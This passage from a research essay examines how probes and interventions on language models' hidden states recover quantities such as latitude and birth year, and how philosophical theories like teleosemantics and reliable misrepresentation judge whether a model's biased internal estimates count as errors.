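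| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The R² values come from names that the probes had not seen in training. Small neural networks did little better than linear probes.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. The hidden state might record only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn one latitude and longitude per country and put every city at its country's centre, so the geometry of the map would come from the probe's labels. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that predicting each place from the average coordinates of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than the probes on Llama-2. A high R² therefore can't rule out the objection.

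### Leaving a country out

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the objection by refitting the probes many times, each time leaving out one country, state, century or similar block, and then applying them to that block. They measured proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions lie closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position does. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For places worldwide, the error more than doubled but stayed far below that level.

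The probes usually put a held-out country in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents location in its own coordinates, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

The probe could misplace these countries even if the model's map is accurate. Suppose that the hidden state has one feature for each country and that the training places have an average latitude of 30 degrees. If the researcher leaves out Italy, its feature is zero throughout the training data, so ridge regression gives it no weight. If no other feature helps, the probe predicts the average of 30 degrees for Rome. If the state also has a feature for southern Europe, which Spain and Greece share, the prediction might rise to 36. The probe would also place other Italian cities several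 degrees too far south, even though the model represents their locations correctly.

An ordinary fit can also hide a real regional bias. If the model placed all of Italy 6 degrees too far south, a probe trained on Italian cities would add 6 to the weight of the Italy feature and read Rome correctly. A held-out fit can show a regional bias that the model doesn't have. Gurnee and Tegmark's result is what we would expect from learned regional offsets, but the probe's readings alone can't rule out a distorted map.

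Larger gaps in the training data make probes less accurate. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places every time. Probes for dates did better, and the one on Llama-2-7B still had an R² of 0.19 with a fifth of the historical figures held out at a time. In Gurnee and Tegmark's test, leaving out a single century made almost no difference, probably because the probe could interpolate between the centuries on either side.

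### How much of the map comes from the names

The spelling of a place's name partly predicts its location. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates in Gurnee and Tegmark's data using only short letter sequences in the names, with an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York City. The probes on Llama-2 score clearly higher than this for the world and the United States. For New York City, the 7B model scores below the spelling method and the 70B model scores within the spelling method's margin of error, so these probes give no evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

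Newer models may not know cities in such detail either. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models coordinates in Los Angeles and London and asked them to describe each location. Without further training, two of the three gave worse descriptions than ones picked at random.

Barenholtz compared Llama-2-7B with static vectors, which summarise the words that tend to occur near a name and involve no further processing. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles reached an R² of 0.79 on both coordinates, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2. The median errors differed more, at 758 kilometres for Llama-2 and 2,448 for the static vectors. Even 758 kilometres is about 7 degrees of latitude, so detecting a bias of 2 or 3 degrees would require averaging over many places.

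Within countries, the probe on Llama-2 ordered places poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz concludes that the model's advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right country. But another of Barenholtz's tests suggests that the hidden states contain more detail about location within countries than this probe found. After everything that a linear model could predict from the country was removed, new probes fitted to what was left raised the correlations within countries to 0.55 and 0.53. The worldwide probe probably missed this detail because separating countries reduces its error far more than ordering places within them.

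The same may be true of dates. Barenholtz's probe, fitted across nearly 2,800 years, hardly ordered people within their century (a correlation of 0.12). In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes to the same model using only people born between 1900 and 1999, and their ridge probe had an R² of about 0.72 on people left out of the fitting. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different people and one predicted deaths while the other predicted births. Still, it suggests fitting the probe to a range of decades rather than millennia when looking for a bias of ten years.

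### Shifting Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 13B about six properties, such as birth year, population and elevation. For each property, they asked about 1,000 well-known people or places. They then fitted output-labelled probes, using partial least squares to find the directions in the hidden states that best predicted the model's own answers. The fit was good for five properties (an R² of at least 0.79) and weak for elevation (0.43). Seven directions together predicted the birth years the model gave with an R² of 0.91.

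Heinzerling and Inui then shifted the hidden states along single directions in 80 steps and recorded the new answers. The unmodified model correctly answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Shifting the hidden state one way along the strongest direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1932 and finally 1941. Shifting it the other way gave 1887, 1882, 1619 and finally 1815. The population of Zittau, a German town, went from 40,000 to 10 million after a small shift, and to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion after larger ones. They suggest that the model may be producing well-known numbers, since 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion have been the populations of China and the world.

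Over 100 test cases per property, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude poses a separate problem for linear probes because it wraps around at 180 degrees. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours in the Pacific, but their longitudes are labelled as about +178 and −172. A linear probe that couldn't distinguish them would predict 3 degrees east for both, which is the longitude of Belgium. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs that a model may represent longitude as a loop.

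### Why a steady effect doesn't fix the scale

The rank correlation would have been just as high if successive shifts had moved Popper's birth year to 1903, 1904 and 1905 instead of 1929, 1957 and 1968.

Even the exact size of each change would not tell us what value the state holds. Let s be the position of the state along the direction, and let g be the rule by which the later layers turn it into an answer:

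answer = g(s)

If the state holds φ(s) instead of s, where φ is any increasing function, and the later layers undo φ before applying g, every answer stays the same, with or without a shift. For example, one model might hold 1902 as Popper's birth year and report it unchanged, while another might hold 1912 and subtract 10 in its later layers. If the researcher shifts both states by 27 years, both models answer 1929. Equal shifts in the state also need not mean equal numbers of years, and AlQuabeh and colleagues found compressed spacing for birth years in Llama-3.1-8B.

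The direction may not be specific to one property. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, shifting activations along the direction for one property changed answers about other properties almost as consistently as answers about the intended one (average rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.65). Some of this overlap is expected, since people born later usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the properties may also share a general small-to-large scale, which the model converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. A position on such a scale would not by itself be too high or too low in years.

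Emneby and colleagues based the size of their shifts on the difference between two real people, which is a more natural unit. They took the model's state for someone born in, say, the 1920s and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the birth year encoded along that direction, the predicted decade should move from the 1920s to the 1980s.

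The probe fitted with ordinary least squares matched the birth years of its training examples best, but swapping along its direction had almost no effect. The predicted decade was typically 37 years from the second person's true decade, the same as with no swap. That distance fell to 27 years with a ridge penalty that the researchers chose for its effect on the model's answers, and to 25 with a direction trained directly on those answers. Part of the remaining distance may come from people whose birth decade the model can't state correctly, because the comparison is with the true decade. Even so, a residual along the least-squares direction is weak evidence about the model's answers, however well that probe fits.

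### Errors in what models state

Models can make one-sided errors when they state facts. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 often dates historical events too late, in the worst case by more than 300 years. It could be that the model represents past dates as later than they were, or that it favours the years most common in its training data when it is uncertain. If those years are recent, the second explanation also predicts dates that are too late for almost every older event. Events from after the favoured years would distinguish the two explanations, because an uncertain model should date them too early.

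A wrong answer can also come from the format. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) found that several families of models flip the sign of a latitude or longitude. A model that gives the latitude of Buenos Aires as 34.6 instead of −34.6 puts the city in the wrong hemisphere, but may well encode that it is in Argentina.

In route-finding, a model's internal map seems to be better than its answers. Vafa and colleagues trained small transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan and concluded from the models' routes that they had not learned the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the most accurate model's internals and found a highly faithful map, and interventions showed that the model was using it. The bad routes may therefore come from how the model locates itself on the map.

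In most studies that compare probes with stated answers, the probes are more accurate. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, estimated statistics such as county unemployment and company assets. A linear probe on the language models' hidden states was more accurate than their written answers, and a few dozen labelled examples were enough to train it. But this may be partly because fitting the probe to true values removes any constant bias, which remains in the written answers. A fair comparison would use the same examples to correct the written answers.

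*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) includes a limited correction of this kind. Its probes estimated how different groups answer survey questions, and their estimates were 22 to 30 percent closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers. Adjusting how evenly the model spread its probabilities hardly improved those answers, so overconfidence doesn't explain the gap. These comparisons measure the size of the errors, but to find a biased belief, a researcher also needs to know whether the probe and the model err in the same direction about the same thing.

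*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses "probe" in a different sense. Its inductive bias probe repeatedly fits a model to small artificial datasets and examines how the model extrapolates, for example whether its predictions about planets follow Newton's laws. This could reveal that a model has learned the wrong law, but not that it represents a city's latitude as too high.

### Famous cities and obscure towns

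An experiment with two groups of places could distinguish a biased belief from missing knowledge. The researcher would fit a latitude probe to well-known cities, freeze it and apply it to obscure towns in the same countries. Using the same countries avoids the offset that misplaced Italy. The researcher would also ask the model for each town's latitude.

Suppose that the well-known cities average 30 degrees north, and that the obscure towns lie at 20 and at 40 degrees. Four invented models could then give these average results:

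| What the model holds for obscure towns | Town at 20°: probe | Town at 20°: stated | Town at 40°: probe | Town at 40°: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A location 4° too far south | 16 | 16 | 36 | 36 |
| Only a faint trace of the location | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| The right location, which it misreports | 20 | 16 | 40 | 36 |
| The right location, in a form the probe can't read properly | 16 | 20 | 36 | 40 |

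The model with a biased belief errs in the same direction at both latitudes, and its statements match the probe's readings. In the model with only a faint trace of a town's location, the features that record the location are weaker than for a famous city, here 60 percent as strong. The probe's readings therefore move only 60 percent of the way from its average of 30 degrees to the true latitude. The model's statements also drift, but towards the model's own default, set at 45 degrees in the table on the assumption that the training text is mostly about Europe and North America. A researcher who tested only the towns at 40 degrees would get a reading of 36 degrees from three of the four models.

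The last row describes a real possibility. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), researchers trained transformers on the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, then added 100 invented cities in "Atlantis". Some training tasks kept the model from adding the new cities to the map it had already learned. A model's hidden states might likewise represent obscure towns separately from famous ones.

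As before, the researcher can check for shrinkage by changing the training average. When the famous cities used for training average 10 degrees, the readings for the model with a faint trace fall to 16 and 28, while those for the model with the biased belief stay at 16 and 36. The researcher can also repeat each question. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) asked GPT-4o 100 times for the coordinates of a column in Innsbruck and found both systematic and random error in the answers. Answers that cluster tightly around a wrong latitude suggest a settled belief, while widely scattered answers suggest that the model is guessing.

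A model that knows only a town's country may treat the town as if it were the capital. The probe and the stated latitude then agree but are both wrong, so the missing knowledge looks very much like a belief. *GPSBench* (2026) lists a similar error, in which models name a nearby city instead of the correct one. To detect this substitution, the researcher should choose towns both north and south of each capital. If the model is substituting the capital, the northern towns will come out too far south and the southern towns too far north, whereas a general southward bias would move both groups south.

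If the probe and the stated latitudes still show the same bias, we can test it by asking the model which of two places is further north instead of asking for coordinates. Mumbai lies at 19 degrees north, so a model that places a town at 16 degrees when the town is really at 20 should rank Mumbai further north. If it correctly ranks the town further north, it probably has better information about the town's location than its stated latitude reflects.

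## When a biased estimate counts as misrepresentation

Suppose the model does rank Mumbai further north than the town. The probe, the stated latitude and the comparison then all put the town at about 16 degrees when it lies at 20, and most people would say the model has the town in the wrong place. That judgment assumes that the hidden state stands for 16 degrees. A state that rises and falls with latitude might instead stand for some other value, or for nothing. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. On some of their theories, a state that is off in the same way every time doesn't misrepresent anything.

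### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposed three criteria for deciding whether part of a language model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property.

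Harding ties each criterion to a test. A probe shows whether the information is in the activations. To test whether the model uses it, she removes only that information and checks whether the model does worse at the task. To test whether misrepresentation is possible, she changes the activations so that the later layers treat the input as having a different property. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate this kind of edit with grammar. After the word "People", a model will probably predict "are". If a researcher edits the state from plural to singular, the model should switch to "is".

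The invented model from the second section would pass all three tests. It stores the length of an x-word passage as z = 1.2x + 3 and reports z as the length. A probe can recover x exactly, and without that information the model could no longer answer questions about length. For the misrepresentation test, a researcher takes the state of a 50-word passage, from which the probe correctly reads 50, and shifts it until the probe reads 60. This raises z from 63 to 75, and the model answers 75, just as it does for a real 60-word passage. The tests therefore establish that the state represents length, but they don't show that the model overestimates every length.

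### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman takes four conditions to be jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether these conditions are also necessary.

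Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman objects that a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation and fail with an accurate one. For example, a driver who uses only the highways will do as well with a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly as with a perfect map. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. The examples are convincing, but they count against Harding's reason for the criterion more than against the criterion itself, since a map that shows the side streets wrongly does misrepresent them.

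The invented model's z would very likely meet Yetman's conditions, because the model can use it to rank passages by length in all sorts of texts. Yet the conditions don't determine which length a given z stands for. Yetman measures information as mutual information:

I(X, Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

H(X) is the entropy of the true length, or how uncertain it is before z is known, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If passages have 25, 50, 75 or 100 words equally often, H(X) is 2 bits. Whether the network stores x, 1.2x + 3 or x², each length has its own z, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is also 2 bits. A biased estimate can therefore represent length just as well as an unbiased one.

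Herrmann and Levinstein are interested in beliefs, so they look for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They require this state to be reasonably accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model to generate text. They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for this purpose, because any state that represents truth could mark a true sentence as false.

This approach replaces a question about a number with one about which sentences the model marks as true. Suppose the invented model reads a 50-word passage and then the sentence "This passage has more than 60 words". If it marks the sentence as true, it has a false belief about the length. Smaller units can't explain the error, because "60" and "words" have fixed meanings in English.

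It is difficult to find a truth probe that works on such sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend starting with sentences that the model should get right, and looking for systematically false beliefs only once the method is reliable. In earlier work, they tested a truth probe on common facts, and its accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when they added sentences containing "not". A probe that fails on "Paris is not the capital of France" may also fail on sentences about length, and its error would look like a false belief held by the model.

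### Occasional error, illusion and reliable misrepresentation

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, borrows a distinction from statistics. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it should. Some critics of the SAT, an American university entrance test, consider it reliable but not valid, because students get similar scores when they retake it but the scores predict success at university badly. Mendelovici argues that mental states could be like this too. She calls it reliable misrepresentation, or "getting things wrong in the same way all the time". Her definition has three parts. A representation R reliably misrepresents a property P if:

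1. R occurs in states that represent objects as having P.
2. Most or all of those objects do not have P.
3. R falsely represents objects as having P, or would do so, whenever the same types of circumstances recur.

Her main example is colour. Some philosophers think that objects don't have the colours we see in them, only surfaces that reflect light in various ways. If they are right, every experience of a tomato as red is false in the same way.

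Mendelovici contrasts this with two more familiar kinds of mistake. One is the occasional error, such as mistaking a fat horse in the distance for a cow. The other is the illusion, which is regular and predictable but is a side effect of a system that is right most of the time. She compares illusions to a test that works for most students but distorts the scores of those who speak English as a second language.

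These categories closely match the kinds of numerical error in the first section. Random noise produces occasional errors, and a uniform bias can be reliable misrepresentation. In the invented model, 50-word passages produce a z of 63, while 63-word passages produce a z of 78.6. If a z of 63 represents a length of 63 words, it is false every time it occurs, and the same holds for every other length. A context-dependent bias is more like an illusion. If a network stores lengths correctly for prose but adds 5 words for lists, its state for 55 words is right about a 55-word story and wrong about a 50-word list.

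Some biases fall between these categories. Suppose that a network stores 0.8x + 10, so that it represents 20 words as 26 and 80 words as 74. It always represents 50 words correctly and every other length incorrectly. In a later paper, *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) considers requiring that a whole system of related representations be wrong, as with colours. That requirement would exclude this network because of a single correct value.

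### Why tracking theories leave no room for a uniform bias

According to tracking theories, a state represents whatever causes it or correlates with it under certain conditions. If the state for "cow" instead represented everything that ever triggers it, it would represent "cow or distant horse" and could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. To avoid it, each theory specifies which conditions fix a state's content, so the state can be wrong in others.

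Mendelovici argues that this solution works for occasional errors but not for reliable ones. A state can't be wrong under the conditions that fix its content, because it represents whatever it tracks there. A reliably wrong state would therefore have to occur outside those conditions. But a state can be wrong and still useful if it is wrong consistently. Even if no car is really red, someone who always sees their car as red can find it in a car park. Such a state is likely to occur under the same conditions that fix content in tracking theories.

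Mendelovici makes the argument against three versions of the theory. In one, a state's content is fixed by the conditions in which the state helps its owner survive or flourish, and seeing the car as red does help. In the teleological version, content is fixed by the conditions in which the state helped the owner's ancestors. What is useful now was probably useful to them too, so the state represents whatever it tracked then. This version allows reliable misrepresentation when the environment has changed since then. She considers such cases unstable, because selection in the new environment will eventually change the content to match what the state now tracks.

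The third version is Jerry Fodor's. In his theory, horses trigger the state for "cow" only because cows do, but cows would trigger it even if horses did not, so the state represents cows. A reliably wrong state, however, has a strong causal link to what it tracks, and there is little reason to think this link depends on another one.

In the invented model, a z of 63 tracks a length of 50 words. Passages of 50 words produced this state throughout training, and the state was useful for ranking them, so a tracking theory will probably count it as representing 50 words, and so as unbiased. Fodor's theory would give a different result only if the link between 50-word passages and this state depended on a link between 63-word passages and the same state, and no such link exists.

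Mendelovici argues that a theory should allow for reliable misrepresentation because it could explain why people succeed at some tasks and fail at others. We can recognise a heavy dictionary in a dark room by lifting it, but we might also infer that it will be hard to lift on the Moon. Perhaps we represent heaviness as a property of the dictionary itself, although we are tracking its relation to the Earth. We would then recognise the dictionary because the representation is consistent, but be wrong about the Moon because it is false. Similarly, the invented model ranks passages correctly but classifies a 50-word passage as too long for a form that allows 60 words.

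She also objects that tracking theories make questions about the world too easy to settle. If seeing colours is useful, and useful states can't be wrong, then we could conclude that colours exist without examining the surface of a tomato. Similarly, a researcher could conclude, without counting any words, that a model's word counts are right because they were useful in training.

### Artiga's defence and Mendelovici's reply

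In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga defends the teleological version, known as teleosemantics. On his account, a sender produces a representation and a receiver responds to it. The representation's content is whatever explains why evolution selected that arrangement.

Artiga points out that this theory allows a state to be wrong most of the time. Cockroaches have fine hairs that detect air movements. When the air moves fast enough, neurons fire and the cockroach tries to escape. Usually no predator is near, but the firing still represents one, because the mechanism evolved thanks to the occasions when there was one. To exclude such cases, Artiga suggests changing "most or all" in Mendelovici's definition to "all", and in 2016 Mendelovici accepted the change.

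Artiga then argues that teleosemantics can handle some cases even under the stricter definition. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical circle surrounded by small ones. Artiga considers this a reliable mistake produced by a mechanism that evolved because it usually gets sizes right. Mendelovici replies that the state representing the apparent size is correct when we look at a circle that really is that size, so the illusion doesn't meet the stricter definition.

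Artiga's other example is toads, which snap at any elongated object that moves in a certain way. A toad raised in a laboratory on moving food pellets would represent the pellets as flies all its life. Mendelovici already allows for cases like this, where the environment has changed.

Artiga concedes that teleosemantics rules out one kind of case. If one property explains why evolution selected a state, and has done so for long enough for selection to act, the state can't represent a different property. Artiga sees no problem with this restriction, because it restates the theory.

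In her reply, Mendelovici says that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly from a theory. She invents the "I'm Psychic Theory", on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true. The theory implies that whatever I imagine about the future will happen. That claim is absurd, even though a defender could say that, given the theory, it only means "if it will happen, it will happen".

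Artiga and Mendelovici also disagree about whether a selected state has to be accurate. Artiga cites a debate about whether people have an innate fear of spiders, in which critics point out that only 0.1 percent of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. Artiga takes the debate to assume that such a fear could evolve only if there were enough poisonous spiders. Mendelovici answers that selection requires the fear to be useful, and that a useful state can still be inaccurate. She seems right in general. A model that slightly overestimates how full a line is will rarely run over the margin, and if overrunning is worse than ending the line too early, the overestimate is useful.

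Mendelovici's argument still requires a way to tell what a state represents without relying on what it tracks. She suggests looking at its psychological role, including the inferences and behaviour it leads to. Researchers can study this role in a language model by changing a hidden state and observing the answers.

### Wrong, or right in other units

An imperial pint is about 20 percent larger than an American one. If a jug holding one imperial pint reads 1.2 pints, the reading is correct in American pints and 20 percent too high in imperial ones. Knowing how much liquid is in the jug isn't enough to tell which description is right.

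The same problem arises with a hidden state that is always 20 percent high. For a 50-word passage, the state holds 60. It may represent 60 words, which is wrong, or 60 units of five sixths of a word each, which is exactly 50 words. Both descriptions predict the same hidden state for every passage, so more data won't help us choose between them. As noted in the second section, a probe trained on true word counts ends up with the same weight in either case.

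A truth-labelled probe finds what a state tracks, because its labels are the true values. Treating its reading as the state's content assumes something like a tracking theory. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that informational theories of representation explain why probes are relevant. It also notes a complication in the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. A state that represented only the information it carried in this sense could never misrepresent anything. Chalmers discusses a further objection, that correlations are easy to find. For example, a state that tracks the number of words in a passage also tracks the number of letters and the time it takes to read the passage aloud.

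*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a more general form of the units problem. Its example is a network that compares pairs of objects. The network's internal steps follow a simple algorithm, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. We can say that the network misrepresents this pair, or that it correctly follows a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception. The second description fits the network perfectly, so to call the exception an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. The paper suggests two possible reasons to prefer it. The simpler algorithm may be better at predicting what the network does, or the larger system may treat the exceptional output as an error and tend to correct it.

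Simplicity gives little reason to call a uniform bias wrong. "Store 1.2 times the number of words" is hardly more complicated than "store the number of words", and it fits the biased values perfectly. Simplicity helps more with the "@@" illusion, assuming the string does restart the model's character count. "Count from the last line break, or from '@@' if it appears" adds an exception that serves no purpose in ordinary prose, so it is more natural to say that the model counts from the line break and that "@@" makes it go wrong.

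### What the later layers do with the estimate

Another way to choose between the two descriptions is to look at how the model uses the state. In the line-breaking example, the line is 50 characters wide, 42 are already used, and "aluminum." needs 10. The model still makes the right decision if it inflates both the count and the width by 20 percent.

If the model inflates only the count, it compares 50.4 with 50. The line seems overfull when it has room for 8 more characters, so the model puts even a 5-character word on the next line. If it inflates only the width, there seem to be 18 characters left, so it adds "aluminum." and makes the line 52 characters long.

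These are real mistakes whatever units the network uses, but they show only that the count and the width don't match, not which of them is wrong. Suppose the count is 20 percent too high, while the width and the length of the next word are correct. If we divide all three values by 1.2, every decision stays the same, but now the count is correct and the other two are too low. So we can't conclude from the model's decisions that the count is the wrong one, though it may seem natural to trust the two lengths that agree.

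We can work out exactly how much this task fixes. Let f(x) be the value that the network holds for a length x, and suppose that the later layers subtract the count from the width and compare the result with the next word. The word fits when

f(width) − f(count) ≥ f(word)

For this rule to be right in every case, a word that exactly fills the line must fall exactly on the boundary. Writing a for the count and b for the length of the word, this means

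f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

If f increases with length, and lengths can take any positive value, the only solution is f(x) = kx for some positive constant k. Adding the same offset to every length would therefore cause mistakes. If the network added 5, the space left would still be 8, but it would represent the length of a 6-character word as 11 and wrongly move the word to the next line. Logarithmic spacing would also fail, unless later layers undid the logarithm before subtracting. Inflating all three lengths by 20 percent would not affect the line breaks, because it only changes k.

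The argument from use therefore fixes only a relative standard and leaves the unit open. An absolute standard requires a link to something whose value doesn't depend on the network, and numerals can provide that link. Suppose a user asks the model to keep each line to 50 characters. If the model represents 50 correctly but overestimates its character count by 20 percent, it will stop after about 42 characters. Smaller units can't explain away this error, because the user's "50" refers to ordinary characters.

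Even this link doesn't show whether the error is in the state or in how later layers use it. The state might hold the right length in smaller units, and the later layers might fail to convert it. As with the form that allows 60 words, the same error in several tasks would suggest that the problem is in the state or in a conversion step that all the tasks share.

### Training as a source of norms

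Training shapes language models in a way that resembles selection, although they have no ancestors. The theory that fits training most closely is an earlier one of Dretske's, which Mendelovici also discusses. In that theory, when an internal state that responds to some feature leads to rewarded behaviour, the reward strengthens the link between the state and the behaviour, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the feature. Similarly, training adjusts a language model's weights to make the correct next token more probable. If a character count helps the model to predict line breaks, training will tend to preserve it for that reason.

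A model's count can be wrong in one sense without anyone outside the model deciding how to read it, because a count that doesn't match the line width leads to misplaced line breaks, which training penalises. But if the model inflates the count and the width equally, its predictions stay the same, so training doesn't correct them. Training supports an absolute standard only to the extent that the training text connects lengths with numerals, as in "a 50-word summary" followed by a summary of 50 words.

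Training also rewards prediction rather than truth. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a state has to misrepresent "by its own lights", and that a language model that predicts the next tokens well doesn't seem to. Suppose most web pages exaggerate a waterfall's height and a model repeats the exaggeration. It predicts the text well but has the height wrong. Someone who takes training as the only source of norms would have to say that the model's state is correct, or that it represents what people write about the waterfall.

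That objection doesn't apply to every bias. Inserting "@@" made the model less likely to predict a newline where one belonged, so it did worse at prediction itself.

Training also weakens one of Mendelovici's objections to teleosemantics, that misrepresentation in a changed environment is unstable because selection continues and the content changes to fit the new environment. A model's weights usually stop changing when its developer releases it. If people then use it on texts unlike its training texts, it can make the same mistake for as long as anyone runs it. The laboratory toad is in a similar position, except that its descendants could adapt to the pellets. If the developer trains the model further on the new texts, however, the content of its states may change while the states stay the same.

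### Verdicts on the earlier cases

The table applies three of these views to cases from earlier sections. For teleosemantics, training takes the place of evolution. Harding's criteria don't assign a number to a state, so the number in that column comes from how the later layers use the state.

| Case | Teleosemantics | Mendelovici | Harding, with the number taken from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every length is 20 percent high | Correct in smaller units | Reliable misrepresentation, if the state's role shows that it stands for words | Wrong if the later layers use it as a number of words |
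| Lists seem 5 words longer than prose | Wrong if lists played little part in training | Illusion | Wrong unless the later layers correct for lists |
| "@@" restarts the character count in prose | Wrong | Illusion | Wrong |
| Obscure towns are 4 degrees too far south | Wrong if well-known places set the scale | Illusion | Wrong if the later layers read all places alike |
| Noise pushes a sum past a carry | Wrong | Occasional error | Wrong |
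| Large numbers lie closer together | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong unless the later layers assume even spacing |
| The state is correct but the answer is wrong | State correct | State correct | State correct |

The clearest disagreement is about the uniform bias. A teleosemanticist sees no error in it because nothing in training distinguished the state's value from the length it tracked. Mendelovici would look at the state's other roles before deciding. If training often required the model to state lengths in numerals, a teleosemanticist might also call the state wrong, because success would then depend on the ordinary unit.

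For lists, the teleosemantic answer depends on the training data. If the model learned from many lists, and its inflated state helped it predict them, the same z may represent 50 words in a list and 55 in prose. Its unit would then vary with context, as a pint does between countries. This description works only if the later layers account for the difference. If they treat a 50-word list and a 55-word story as equally long, the model has made a mistake that a change of units can't remove.

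Yetman's conditions determine only whether a state represents a quantity, so they can't settle whether any row is a case of misrepresentation. Herrmann and Levinstein's approach could settle this wherever the model marks a sentence as true or false. For the obscure towns, a researcher could test the sentence "This town is further south than Mumbai". Logarithmic spacing would not count as misrepresentation under their approach as long as the model accepted true sentences about numbers and rejected false ones.

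The verdict on the towns would change if the model placed every city in the world 4 degrees too far south. A teleosemanticist could then say that the model measures latitude from a different zero. This is a reasonable description of old French maps, which give longitude relative to Paris instead of Greenwich. But the zero of latitude is the equator, which also divides the hemispheres. If a town lies 2 degrees north and the model represents it as 2 degrees south, we can ask the model which hemisphere the town is in. If it answers "southern", it is treating the equator as its zero, and the state is wrong.
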